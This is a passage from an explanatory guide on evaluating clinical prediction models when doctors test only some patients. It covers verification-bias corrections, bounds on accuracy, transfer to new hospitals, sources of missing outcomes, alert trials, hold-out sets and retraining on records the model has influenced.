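Before a hospital uses a model, someone has to estimate how often it will be right, usually with a held-out test set, a share of the records set aside before training. Good results on those records show that the model has learned more than the peculiarities of its training patients, but not that the labels are correct, because the same doctors decided whom to test in both parts of the data.

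In the equal-risk example, a model that used only the risk factor had an AUC of 0.66 against recorded diagnoses and 0.5 against true disease status. A held-out set from the same clinic would give about 0.66 again, and a larger set would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 0.5. Data from a second hospital would also appear to confirm the 0.66 if doctors there suspected the same kinds of patients.

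Keeping only tested patients in the held-out set makes the labels more reliable but leaves an unrepresentative group. The electrocardiogram models described earlier ranked catheterised patients fairly well but ranked untested patients worse than chance.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease, and doctors test most of the flagged patients and few of the others.

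| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Tested | 160 | 80 |
| Tested and ill | 80 | 4 |
| Tested and healthy | 80 | 76 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Among tested patients, sensitivity is 95% (80 of 84) and specificity is 49% (76 of 156), so the model seems to miss almost no ill patients but raise many false alarms. Counting untested patients as healthy would raise specificity to 87% and leave sensitivity at 95%.

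Verification bias distorts both of the first two figures. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that assumes untested patients are ill at the same rate as tested patients with the same flag status. Half of the tested patients with a flag were ill, which implies 100 cases among all 200 flagged patients. Of the tested patients without a flag, 5% were ill, which implies 40 cases among all 800. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 100 out of 140, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 760 out of 860, or 88%. The model misses more than a quarter of cases, and its false alarm rate is far lower than the uncorrected figure suggested.

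In general, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of tested patients in each group who are ill. Then

corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

corrected specificity = n₂(1 − p₂) ÷ [n₁(1 − p₁) + n₂(1 − p₂)].

Weighting by testing probability, as in the previous section, gives the same answer.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies this correction to a test for breast cancer in which doctors draw cells from a lump through a thin needle. The correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, while the specificity stayed above 99%.

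#### When testing depends on more than the flag

The correction assumes that testing depends only on the flag, which is the same assumption weighting makes when the flag is the only recorded fact. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if doctors also use other information to decide whom to test, the illness rate among tested flagged patients can be a poor estimate of the rate among all flagged patients.

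This assumption suits a screening test better than a model evaluated on old records. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy largely because of a blood result, so that result explains much of who has one. But the doctors in old records never saw the model's flag. They ordered tests because of symptoms, risk factors and hunches, which only partly overlap with whatever led the model to flag a patient.

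If the record contains the doctors' reasons for testing, the team can apply the correction within smaller groups. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for prostate screening in which the decision to do a biopsy depends on three tests instead of one. But the groups soon become too small to give stable estimates. Suppose 100 of the 800 unflagged patients have symptoms, and doctors tested 60 of them and found all 4 cases. The other 20 tests, among the 700 patients without symptoms, found nothing. Correcting within each group gives a sensitivity of 94% instead of 71%. If just one of those 20 tests had found a case, it would count as 35 cases in the corrected estimate, and the sensitivity would fall back to 71%.

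#### When few missed cases are known

Even without subgroups, the correction depends heavily on how many ill patients the model missed but doctors happened to test. The main example has only 4 such patients. With 3, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with 5 it would be 67%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, measured this instability by simulating screening studies of 5,000 people. One person in ten had the disease, the test's true AUC was 0.75, and whether people had the definitive test depended only on the screening result, as the correction requires. When 10% of people had the definitive test, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all have the definitive test. The usual 95% confidence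 intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

Giving more people the definitive test didn't improve the accuracy estimates if almost none of those tests went to people with low screening results. When Cronin and Vickers raised the share tested to 60% in this way, the estimates still ranged from 0.552 to 0.819.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A 2003 study of the prostate-specific antigen test had biopsies for 705 of 6,691 men and reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. None of the biopsied men under 60 with the lowest test results had cancer. Cronin and Vickers estimated that a single cancer among them would have reduced the AUC to 0.78. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 known missed cases. Changing that number to 25 raised its corrected sensitivity only from 65% to 68%, and changing it to 40 lowered it only to 62%. A team that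 reports a corrected figure should therefore say how many known missed cases went into the calculation.

### The limits of what the records can show

A team can also calculate the range of sensitivities that the records allow without assuming anything about untested patients. In the main example, 40 flagged and 720 unflagged patients had no test. Sensitivity is lowest if none of the 40 are ill and all of the 720 are, which gives 80 out of 804, or 10%. It is highest if all of the 40 are ill and none of the 720 are, which gives 120 out of 124, or 97%.

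Such extremes are medically absurd, and more believable assumptions narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of the outcome can differ between people with known and unknown outcomes who otherwise look the same in the data. The odds are the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy. If half of the tested patients are ill, their odds are 1. If the odds for similar untested patients can differ by at most a factor of 2, they must lie between 0.5 and 2, which means a risk between one third and two thirds.

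Applying this idea to the example, with the flag as the only recorded fact, gives the following ranges:

| Assumption about untested patients, compared with tested patients who have the same flag | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be ill | 71% | 88% |
| No more likely to be ill | 67% to 96% | 86% to 89% |
| Odds of illness within a factor of 2 | 56% to 83% | 87% to 89% |
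| Odds of illness within a factor of 5 | 36% to 91% | 85% to 90% |
| No assumption | 10% to 97% | 39% to 91% |

The second row fits doctors who pick out the sicker patients within each group. The Begg and Greenes figure of 71% is near the bottom of that range because good clinical judgement would leave fewer missed cases among the 720 untested patients than the correction estimates. If doctors had found every case, the uncorrected 95% would be right. The correction can therefore make a good model look poor, and omitting it carries the opposite risk.

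The records can't show which row is correct, so the team can look for the limit on the odds at which its conclusion fails. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 50%, the model passes until that limit reaches about 2.6. The team can then ask the doctors whether the patients they didn't test could have differed that much from those they did.

#### Two models that look identical

Collecting more records of the same kind does not narrow these ranges. In an example from Mansouri, only a quarter of people have a known outcome, and half of those outcomes are positive. One model predicts a negative outcome for everyone, and another predicts a positive one. Both have a 50% error rate among people with known outcomes, so these records can't be used to tell which model is more accurate overall. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of people and the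 second for 87.5%. If they are all positive, these figures are reversed.

Mansouri focuses mainly on a model's largest errors, measuring the average error among a chosen share of people for whom the model does worst, such as 5%. The method calculates the lowest and highest values of this average that fit the data and the limit on the odds, then widens the range to allow for sampling error. A hospital can accept a model if the top of its range is below the highest error the hospital allows, and can prefer the model with the lower range if two models' ranges don't overlap. A larger sample reduces the part of the range due to sampling error, but not the part due to hidden outcomes.

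Finding some of the hidden outcomes does reduce that part. A hospital might, for example, link its records to those of other hospitals where its patients later went for care. Mansouri works out which outcomes to recover first for a given budget, giving priority to those that the data leave most uncertain and that would change the measured error most. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing them this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed error threshold, compared with 16% for a random choice. The gain might differ for medical records, and the calculation treats the contribution of the recovered outcomes as known exactly.

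### Forecasting errors at another hospital

A model often moves to a hospital with different patients, which adds a second problem to the missing outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at the first hospital | 50% | 50% |
| Testing rate at the first hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 30% |
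| Share of patients at the new hospital | 20% | 80% |

Four in five tested patients at the first hospital are young, so the measured error rate is only 14%. Correcting for unequal testing raises it to 20%. Correcting only for the older population at the new hospital also gives 20%. The team has to make both corrections to find the model's real error rate at the new hospital, which will be 26%.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a method that does this before anyone at the new hospital has used the model. It needs records with some known outcomes from the first hospital, and patient characteristics without any outcomes from the new one. The method has two parts:

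forecast error = average predicted error at the new hospital + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) among tested patients at the first hospital

For the first part, the team trains a separate model on tested patients to predict the original model's error for each kind of patient. It then averages these predictions over the new hospital's patients. In the example, suppose the separate model correctly predicts an error rate of 10% for younger patients but predicts 25% for older ones. The first part is then 22%.

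The second part corrects the predictions. Each tested patient gets a weight, which is larger if similar patients are common at the new hospital, rare at the first one, or seldom tested. Here the weight is 0.5 for younger patients and 8 for older ones. The actual error rate among tested older patients is 5 percentage points above the prediction, and four fifths of the new hospital's patients are older, so the correction adds 4 points, bringing the total to 26%.

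Combining the two parts gives some protection against mistakes. If the predicted errors are right, the second part averages zero even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the second part cancels the mistakes in the predicted errors. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, which is usually small.

#### What the method assumes

The forecast relies on the two assumptions behind weighting: at the first hospital, doctors must not choose whom to test using unrecorded signs of illness, and every kind of patient must have some chance of a test. The move to a new hospital adds two more:

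- Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.
- The new hospital has no kind of patient who is almost absent from the first.

Analysts can't confirm from the data that doctors used only recorded facts to decide whom to test, or that risks match across hospitals. Risks could differ if, for example, one hospital receives patients later in their illness.

#### Results in intensive care

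Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a public database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on data from one large hospital in the South and forecast the model's errors at three others, where patients' ages and ethnicities differed from those at the first.

The first experiment used real patient characteristics but simulated the disease and the testing, so the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk, and the researchers made them progressively less likely to have a known outcome while keeping the overall share of known outcomes at about 30%. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for testing or only for the change in patients could be badly wrong. Multiplying the two sets of weights without predicting the errors also gave biased estimates.

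The advantage was smaller when the measure of accuracy also included random variation. At one hospital, correcting only for the change in patients did about as well, and at another, correcting only for testing did as well. The results for the third were too uncertain to show which correction was most accurate.

In the second experiment, Ulichney and Coston used real blood tests, such as troponin, that doctors had ordered for only some patients. The methods often gave different estimates. For one marker of heart strain, the error measured at the first hospital was well below the error that the combined method forecast for two of the new hospitals. The experiment shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show that the combined forecast was correct, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered.

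In further simulations, which are the most relevant to diagnostic suspicion, they added a hidden factor that affected both which patients had a known outcome and what that outcome was. When the factor was mild, the combined method performed about as well as any alternative, but every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

The experiments on eICU data also used mean absolute error, the average gap between a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Worse predictions can have a lower error on this measure. If 20% of a group is ill, a model that correctly gives everyone a 20% risk has a mean absolute error of 0.32, while a model that gives everyone a 0% risk has an error of 0.20. The method works with other measures, and a team should choose one whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are correct, such as the average squared gap.

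### Using later events and differences between shifts

The remaining approaches add information about untested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used two of these approaches in the 2022 study that found both over-testing and under-testing for heart attack.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on tested patients to predict who would test positive, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. A high predicted risk in an untested patient can mean either that the doctor made a mistake or that the doctor had information the model lacked. To distinguish the two, they checked what happened to these patients later. The patients often went on to have serious heart problems or die, so in many cases reassuring information available only to the doctor does not explain the decision not to test.

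Later events can support a model but cannot prove it accurate, because frail patients may die for other reasons, as in the electrocardiogram study. The evidence is stronger if the events are specific to the disease and the analysis excludes patients who were too ill for treatment.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared emergency department shifts, because some doctors test far more readily than others. Patients rarely choose when to fall ill, so those who arrive during shifts with more testing should resemble those who arrive during shifts with less. High-risk patients did better on shifts with more testing, which supports the conclusion that doctors on the other shifts were missing treatable disease.

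The same comparison can reveal cases that a new model would miss. Take two hypothetical sets of 1,000 patients whom the model would not flag:

| | Shifts that test often | Shifts that test seldom |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a flag | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tested | 200 | 80 |
| Cases found | 16 | 8 |

If the two sets of patients are alike, the second also contains at least 16 cases, so the doctors on those shifts missed at least 8. The 120 extra tests found 8 extra cases, a yield of 6.7%. This is the disease rate among patients who would be tested only on the shifts that test more, provided those shifts would also have tested everyone the other shifts tested. A team with only the second set of records would count 8 cases missed by the model instead of 16 and overstate the model's sensitivity.

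The comparison provides no information about the 800 patients whom neither group of doctors would test. It also fails if the shifts differ in other ways. Night shifts might have sicker patients, and doctors who test more might also treat more aggressively, which would also affect survival. The team should check that patients on the two kinds of shift have similar ages, complaints and vital signs. The comparison also requires many patients, because there are few extra cases.

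### Asking experts what would have happened

Sometimes no later event reveals the missing outcome. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. If a model's training data count these deaths as failures to recover, the model learns to reproduce the doctors' expectations, whether or not they were correct. Withdrawing life support is a treatment decision, but it hides the outcome in much the same way as a decision not to test.

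Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to judge patients at one American centre whose potential to recover was uncertain. Of 2,391 patients, 620 woke up and survived to leave hospital, 340 had a clearly poor outcome, and the 1,431 uncertain patients died after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest. The share of all patients who could have recovered is 26% if every uncertain patient would have died anyway and 86% if they all would have survived. Elmer and colleagues considered this range too broad to be useful.

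Groups of three or four specialists saw a detailed summary of each uncertain case, including brain scans, and could ask for more information. Each specialist then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The review took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 43 minutes per uncertain case.

All the experts put the chance below 1% for 36% of the uncertain patients and at 1% or more for 16%. They disagreed about the other 48%. Individual experts were fairly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same case again at least a year later, so differences between experts accounted for much of the disagreement.

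Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The experts typically judged these patients more likely than not to recover, and none put any patient's chance of recovery at 25% or less. This suggests that the experts weren't unduly pessimistic in clear cases. The check can't detect undue optimism because it included no patients known to have had a poor outcome. In the uncertain cases, the experts also knew that the patient had died, which may have lowered their estimates.

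#### Similar rankings, different probabilities

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these expert judgements to compare prediction models. Their slightly different selection of patients consisted of 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 without. They scored each model separately on the two groups, using real outcomes where these were known and the experts' average estimate where they were not.

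| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards expert views | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly adjusted towards expert views | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. For patients whose outcomes were uncertain, the first model's estimates of recovery differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, even though all three models had similar AUCs. A family relying on that model might be told that recovery was quite likely when most specialists thought it nearly impossible.

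The models that agreed better with the experts did worse on patients with known outcomes. The third model's Brier score of 0.407 is much worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every patient a 50% chance. Shen and colleagues trained the adjusted models to give more weight to poor outcomes, and the strongest adjustment pushed almost every estimate towards zero, including the estimates for patients who recovered.

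A model may be unable to predict accurately both for patients with known outcomes and for those without. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, partly because doctors' decisions had removed many patients with a poor outlook from that group. If the model's inputs don't capture what made doctors pessimistic, two patients with identical inputs can belong to different groups and have very different chances of recovery.

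Shen and colleagues show that models with good results on patients with known outcomes can still differ greatly on patients whose outcomes are unknown. They don't treat the expert estimates as the truth, and matching those estimates closely doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

Expert review of untested patients can also reproduce diagnostic suspicion bias. Reviewers who see that a patient smokes and has diabetes may suspect heart disease for the same reasons as the original doctor. A team can hide the doctor's testing decision, mix in both ill and healthy patients who were tested, and check whether reviewers judge both groups correctly. But reviewers cannot take into account an important symptom that the record omits.

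### Testing a random sample

The most direct way to learn how many untested patients are ill is to test a random sample of them. The sample has to come from new patients, since a test today may not show whether someone was ill two years ago. A computer randomly selects some of the patients whose doctors decided against the test, and the hospital offers it to them anyway.

Suppose the hospital repeats the main example with 1,000 new patients and gets the same results from the doctors' usual tests. It then tests all 40 flagged patients whom the doctors had not tested and finds 10 cases. It also tests a random 200 of the 720 untested unflagged patients and finds 2 cases. At that rate, the 720 would include about 7 cases, in addition to the 4 that doctors found among the other unflagged patients. The flagged patients include 90 cases in total, so the estimated sensitivity is 90 out of about 101,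 or 89%.

Allowing for chance in the sample of 200, the 95% range is about 75% to 95%. This is much narrower than the range of 10% to 97% from the records alone, and it requires no assumption about why doctors left these patients untested. With 400 random tests and the same yield, the lower end would rise to about 80%.

A purely random sample can be inefficient, because most patients without a flag are healthy. The team can instead give some patients a higher chance of selection, such as those just below the model's threshold, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The team knows these chances exactly because it set them, unlike the testing probabilities in old records. Every untested patient still needs some chance of selection, or the sample will again leave out a group.

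#### False positives and refusals

False positives are a serious problem when the disease is rare. If 1% of the 200 patients are ill and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the hospital can expect 2 true positives and about 10 false ones. Counting all 12 as cases would make the model's sensitivity look much worse than it is. The patients with false positives may also have unnecessary further tests.

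Patients can refuse testing, and those who refuse may differ from those who accept. If 60 of the 200 decline, the team still has the original problem on a smaller scale and should calculate bounds for the missing results.

Whether random testing is ethical depends mainly on the test. A blood test carries little risk, and a laboratory may be able to run it on blood left over from a routine sample. Catheterisation can injure an artery, so doing it on randomly chosen patients whom doctors consider healthy would be hard to justify. A hospital might instead give these patients a safer scan and catheterise only those with abnormal results. But the study would then miss disease that the scan can't detect, so it would still have verification bias, though in a different form.

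### Choosing where to get the missing outcomes

| Source of outcomes | Cost | Risk to patients | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | Low if records are easy to link | Little beyond the loss of privacy | Whether patients whom the model rates as high risk have more serious events, even without a test |
| Differences between shifts | Low, but requires many patients | Little beyond the loss of privacy | How much disease some doctors find and others miss |
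| Expert review | High in specialists' time | Little beyond the loss of privacy | Whether the model agrees with informed judgement |
| Random testing | High, especially for rare diseases | Harm from the test and from false positives | How many untested patients are ill, within a margin of error |

If a test is cheap and safe, testing a random sample of patients is usually worth the expense because it gives more direct evidence than the other sources. The team can also use the results to measure the error in those sources. If the random sample has a 1% disease rate and expert reviewers had estimated 4% for the same patients, the team knows not to trust the reviewers' estimates for the remaining patients.

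For a risky test, the team can start by looking at patients' later events and, if the hospital has enough patients, compare shifts. Expert review makes most sense when the outcome is permanently hidden, as it is after doctors withdraw life support. If the hospital still can't establish the model's sensitivity, it could run the model without showing doctors the results while it collects more outcomes, or show the model's alerts for a random share of patients.

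## Monitoring a deployed model that changes who gets tested

Once a hospital shows doctors a model's predictions, they change who gets tested. The model flags a patient, the doctor orders a test, and the test finds disease that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. The hospital then counts the prediction as correct when it checks the model, and the team uses the diagnosis as a positive label when it trains the next version.

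### A useless model that appears to work

Suppose a disease affects 10% of every kind of patient, and a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients based on a characteristic unrelated to the disease. Doctors test a random 90% of the flagged patients and a random 10% of the rest, using a test that is always correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 80 |
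| Tested | 180 | 80 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 18 | 8 |
| Recorded rate | 9% | 1% |
| Yield | 10% | 10% |

The disease now looks nine times as common in flagged patients as in the others. The model's apparent sensitivity is 69% (18 of 26 recorded cases), but it flagged only 20 of the 100 people who were ill, the number expected from picking 200 patients at random. Its AUC is 0.75 against recorded diagnoses and 0.5 against true disease status.

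A problem may not show up in hospital totals, because the model changed only which patients had the tests. If doctors had tested 260 patients at random before the launch, they would also have found 26 cases.

A new version trained on these records would learn to assign flagged patients nine times the risk of the others. The ratio stays at nine as long as doctors respond to flags in the same way. But if the hospital reacts to these figures by testing every flagged patient and only 5% of the others, the next records will show 20 cases among flagged patients (10%) and 4 among the others (0.5%), a ratio of 20.

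The equal yields expose the model here, but only because doctors tested at random within each group. Otherwise yields can mislead, as explained earlier.

### What alerts have done in live hospitals

The best evidence comes from trials that run one model on everyone and show its alerts for only some patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. The model checks ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out half or less of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan, or echocardiogram, confirms the diagnosis.

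| Patients the model flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| New diagnoses | 79 | 50 |
| Yield | 34% | 20% |

Among all the patients, 1.5% received a new diagnosis when doctors could see the alerts and 1.1% when they couldn't. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally ill, so the alerts probably changed how much disease doctors recorded. The alerts did not increase the number of scans. Flagged patients whose alerts were visible saw a cardiologist more often (29.3% against 23.5%). This may have helped doctors scan the right people, but Tsai and colleagues decided to examine consultations only after seeing the data.

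A doctor who knows about an alert might also read a borderline scan as abnormal. That would mostly add cases with an ejection fraction just below the 50% cutoff. The clearest increase was among patients at 31% to 40%, so biased reading is an unlikely explanation.

The trial's counts also give a rough idea of how much visible alerts can inflate a model's measured sensitivity. Flagged patients made up about two thirds of new diagnoses when alerts were hidden from doctors and about three quarters when doctors could see them. The same model's sensitivity, calculated from the records, would therefore have looked higher in the second group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

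In EAGLE, an earlier trial in primary care, alerts raised the rate of new diagnoses among flagged patients from 14.5% to 19.5%. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, doctors ordered more echocardiograms for flagged patients but about the same number overall. Testing shifted in the same way in the worked example, but the model in EAGLE was useful.

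Sepsis alerts can increase the testing that produces sepsis labels. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out the design of SCREEN, in which 45 wards at five hospitals switched from hidden to visible alerts in random order. After an alert, patients on wards with visible alerts were 1.3 times as likely to have a lactate test within 12 hours and about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. When effective treatment reduces deaths while testing rises, a hospital might wrongly suspect that it is finding harmless disease.

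*The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a hospital that introduced an alert and a response team together. Lactate tests and blood cultures became more frequent, and patients had fewer signs of organ failure when staff identified their sepsis. Either earlier recognition or counting milder cases would produce this pattern, and either could lower the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody lived longer.

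*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors documented more kidney injury when they had alerts. Mortality was no lower, but fewer patients got worse.

The effect of extra tests on recorded incidence depends on when they happen. *Design, validation and implementation of an automated e-alert for acute kidney injury* reports that after a Dutch hospital introduced a kidney alert, the share of alerts followed by another creatinine test within two days rose from 56.6% to 65.8%. The number of patients who triggered the alert barely changed, from 866 in the six months before the launch to 853 in the six months after. The alert appeared only once a patient had met the criteria, so the follow-up test could not add a new case. An alert that predicts kidney injury in advance could add cases, because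 it can prompt tests in patients who have not yet met the criteria.

Staff may also ignore alerts, which weakens the loop. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, 19.7% of children with a sepsis alert at admission had a lactate test, compared with 77.1% of children without an alert whom doctors suspected of having sepsis.

### When alerts prevent tests

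Some models advise doctors against a test because the result will probably be normal. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) show in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* that such a model can look bad even when it is good. They describe three classes of label selection, in which only some patients have a known outcome, and simulate five scenarios with different causes.

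When patients' recorded characteristics affected selection, the measured AUC could be misleading, because such selection changes the mix of easy and difficult cases even if the risk at each score is right. When the outcome itself affected selection, the error appeared in calibration. For example, if doctors test 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, then in a group where 20% are ill, 50% of those tested will be ill. Weighting by each patient's chance of having a known outcome recovered the correct figures if the researchers had specified those chances properly.

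Corbin and colleagues then trained three models to flag low-yield laboratory tests and simulated doctors cancelling some of the flagged tests. The AUC among patients who still had the test was up to 20% below the model's actual AUC. A hospital relying on the lower figure might switch off a model that worked.

In a hypothetical example, doctors plan 1,000 tests, and the model flags 600 as probably normal. If doctors do every test, 30 of the flagged tests and 120 of the other 400 will be abnormal, and the flag's AUC is 0.74. If they instead cancel nine in ten flagged tests, most of the normal results that the model predicted correctly never enter the record. The 60 flagged tests that remain include 3 abnormal results, and the AUC appears to be 0.57.

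Corbin and colleagues propose withholding some alerts at random and weighting the results. Suppose doctors cancel every flagged test they are warned about, but the system hides the warning for a random 10% of flagged patients. Those 60 tests go ahead, each counts ten times, and the AUC returns to 0.74. The hospital chose the 10% itself, so it knows the weights exactly. In the simulated deployment, this procedure recovered the models' true performance. Like the corrections described earlier, it has difficulty with small numbers, since only 3 abnormal results stand for 30 here.

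If doctors order a test despite a warning, the hospital should not add the results to the random exceptions. The doctors may have ordered the test because those patients looked ill.

### Random exceptions when alerts prompt tests

Hiding alerts works differently for a model that detects undiagnosed disease, because patients whose alerts are hidden may not be tested at all. Comparing them with patients whose alerts are shown then measures how much the alerts change the records.

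Suppose the useless model runs on 20,000 patients and flags 4,000, and the hospital hides the alert for a random 800 of them. If doctors test these 800 at the same 10% rate as unflagged patients, they will find about 8 cases, a recorded rate of 1%. The recorded rate among flagged patients with visible alerts is 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden-alert group is about 0.4% to 2%, so the hospital can tell that the alerts produced most of the apparent risk.

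Doctors still act on their own suspicions when the alerts are hidden. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who could not see the alerts scanned 43% of flagged patients and about 15% of the others, presumably because they had noticed some of the same warning signs. Measuring the model's sensitivity therefore still requires the random testing described earlier.

### When it is acceptable to hide an alert

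In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine when a hospital may withhold a model's predictions from some patients' doctors. Patients in this "hold-out set" can still have every test and treatment, but their doctors must decide without the model's score. The argument for a hold-out set is that it keeps later predictions accurate for everyone, while a few patients temporarily lose some benefit. The main objection is that a doctor owes each patient the best information available.

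Chislett and colleagues contrast two models. A Scottish score called SPARRA estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. It is one of many things a general practitioner considers, and any harm from hiding it would probably be small and slow. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and treating a patient in response to an alert may save their life. Chislett and colleagues conclude that hiding these alerts would grossly violate research ethics, with or without consent.

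This conclusion assumes that the alerts help. Before the SCREEN trial, nobody knew whether its sepsis alert saved lives, and the trial hid the alert from the staff treating about half of 60,000 patients. Now that the trial has found lower mortality with the alert, hiding it would be much harder to defend. Random exceptions are therefore easiest to justify at launch, before anyone knows whether an alert helps.

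*Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* describes another precedent, a trial in which the kidney alerts for patients randomly assigned to usual care were "silent", meaning that doctors never saw them. The Taiwanese ECG trial obtained consent from the attending doctors but not from the patients, on the grounds that the risk was minimal.

Asking every patient for consent respects their choice but can bias the sample, since volunteers differ from other people. Chislett and colleagues suggest that choosing whole hospitals or areas at random may be fairer to patients treated side by side, if those places are representative. Choosing whole sites also stops doctors from learning what the model tends to flag and using that knowledge on patients whose alerts are hidden. Exceptions to an alert that discourages testing are easier to accept, because the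 patient just gets a test that the doctor already wanted.

### Retraining on records that the model has influenced

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the data used to judge it. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient then dies. A predicted diagnosis can confirm itself in a similar way when the prediction prompts a test.

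Treatment can have the opposite effect. A new model trained on later heart attacks will underestimate the risk of flagged patients whom doctors treated successfully. The direction of the error therefore depends largely on whether the label is a diagnosis or a later complication.

Repeatedly retraining a model can cause its risk scores to settle at unhelpful values. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient needed more treatment.

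Developers of live models already face this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see version 3 of SPARRA, and might act on it, while its developers were building version 4. But most evidence on how retraining goes wrong and how to fix it is still theoretical or simulated. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a way to detect whether predictions affect outcomes, using a breast cancer dataset with simulated outcomes.

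Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend training each new version of a model only on a hold-out set of patients whose doctors did not see the old version's scores. Flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat cannot replace this set, because the doctors had reasons for not treating them. When the model predicts a diagnosis, the hold-out set removes the old version's influence but not the unequal testing that existed before it, so the team still needs to correct for untested patients.

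#### How many patients to hold out

A larger hold-out set gives a better model but leaves more patients without its help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost for N patients, n of them held out, as

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The best n makes the total as small as possible.

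They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best hold-out set size was 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave a size of 13,313 but almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little. The calculation used synthetic data and published estimates, and no hospital has shown that it works in practice.

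Under one common assumption about how models improve with more data, the best number of patients to hold out grows with the square root of the population. A health system four times as large would need to hold out only twice as many. A small hospital would have to hold out a much larger share of its patients, so it may do better to join with other hospitals or leave the model unchanged.

### What to log and what to watch for

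A hospital needs to log the following for every patient the model scores, including those it doesn't flag:

- the score, the version of the model and the time;
- whether a doctor saw an alert, and the probability of a random exception;
- whether a doctor had already ordered the test before the alert appeared;
- the test result and how severe the disease was at diagnosis;
- later severe outcomes, including those at other hospitals if possible.

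The order time matters because a test ordered an hour before the alert cannot be the alert's doing.

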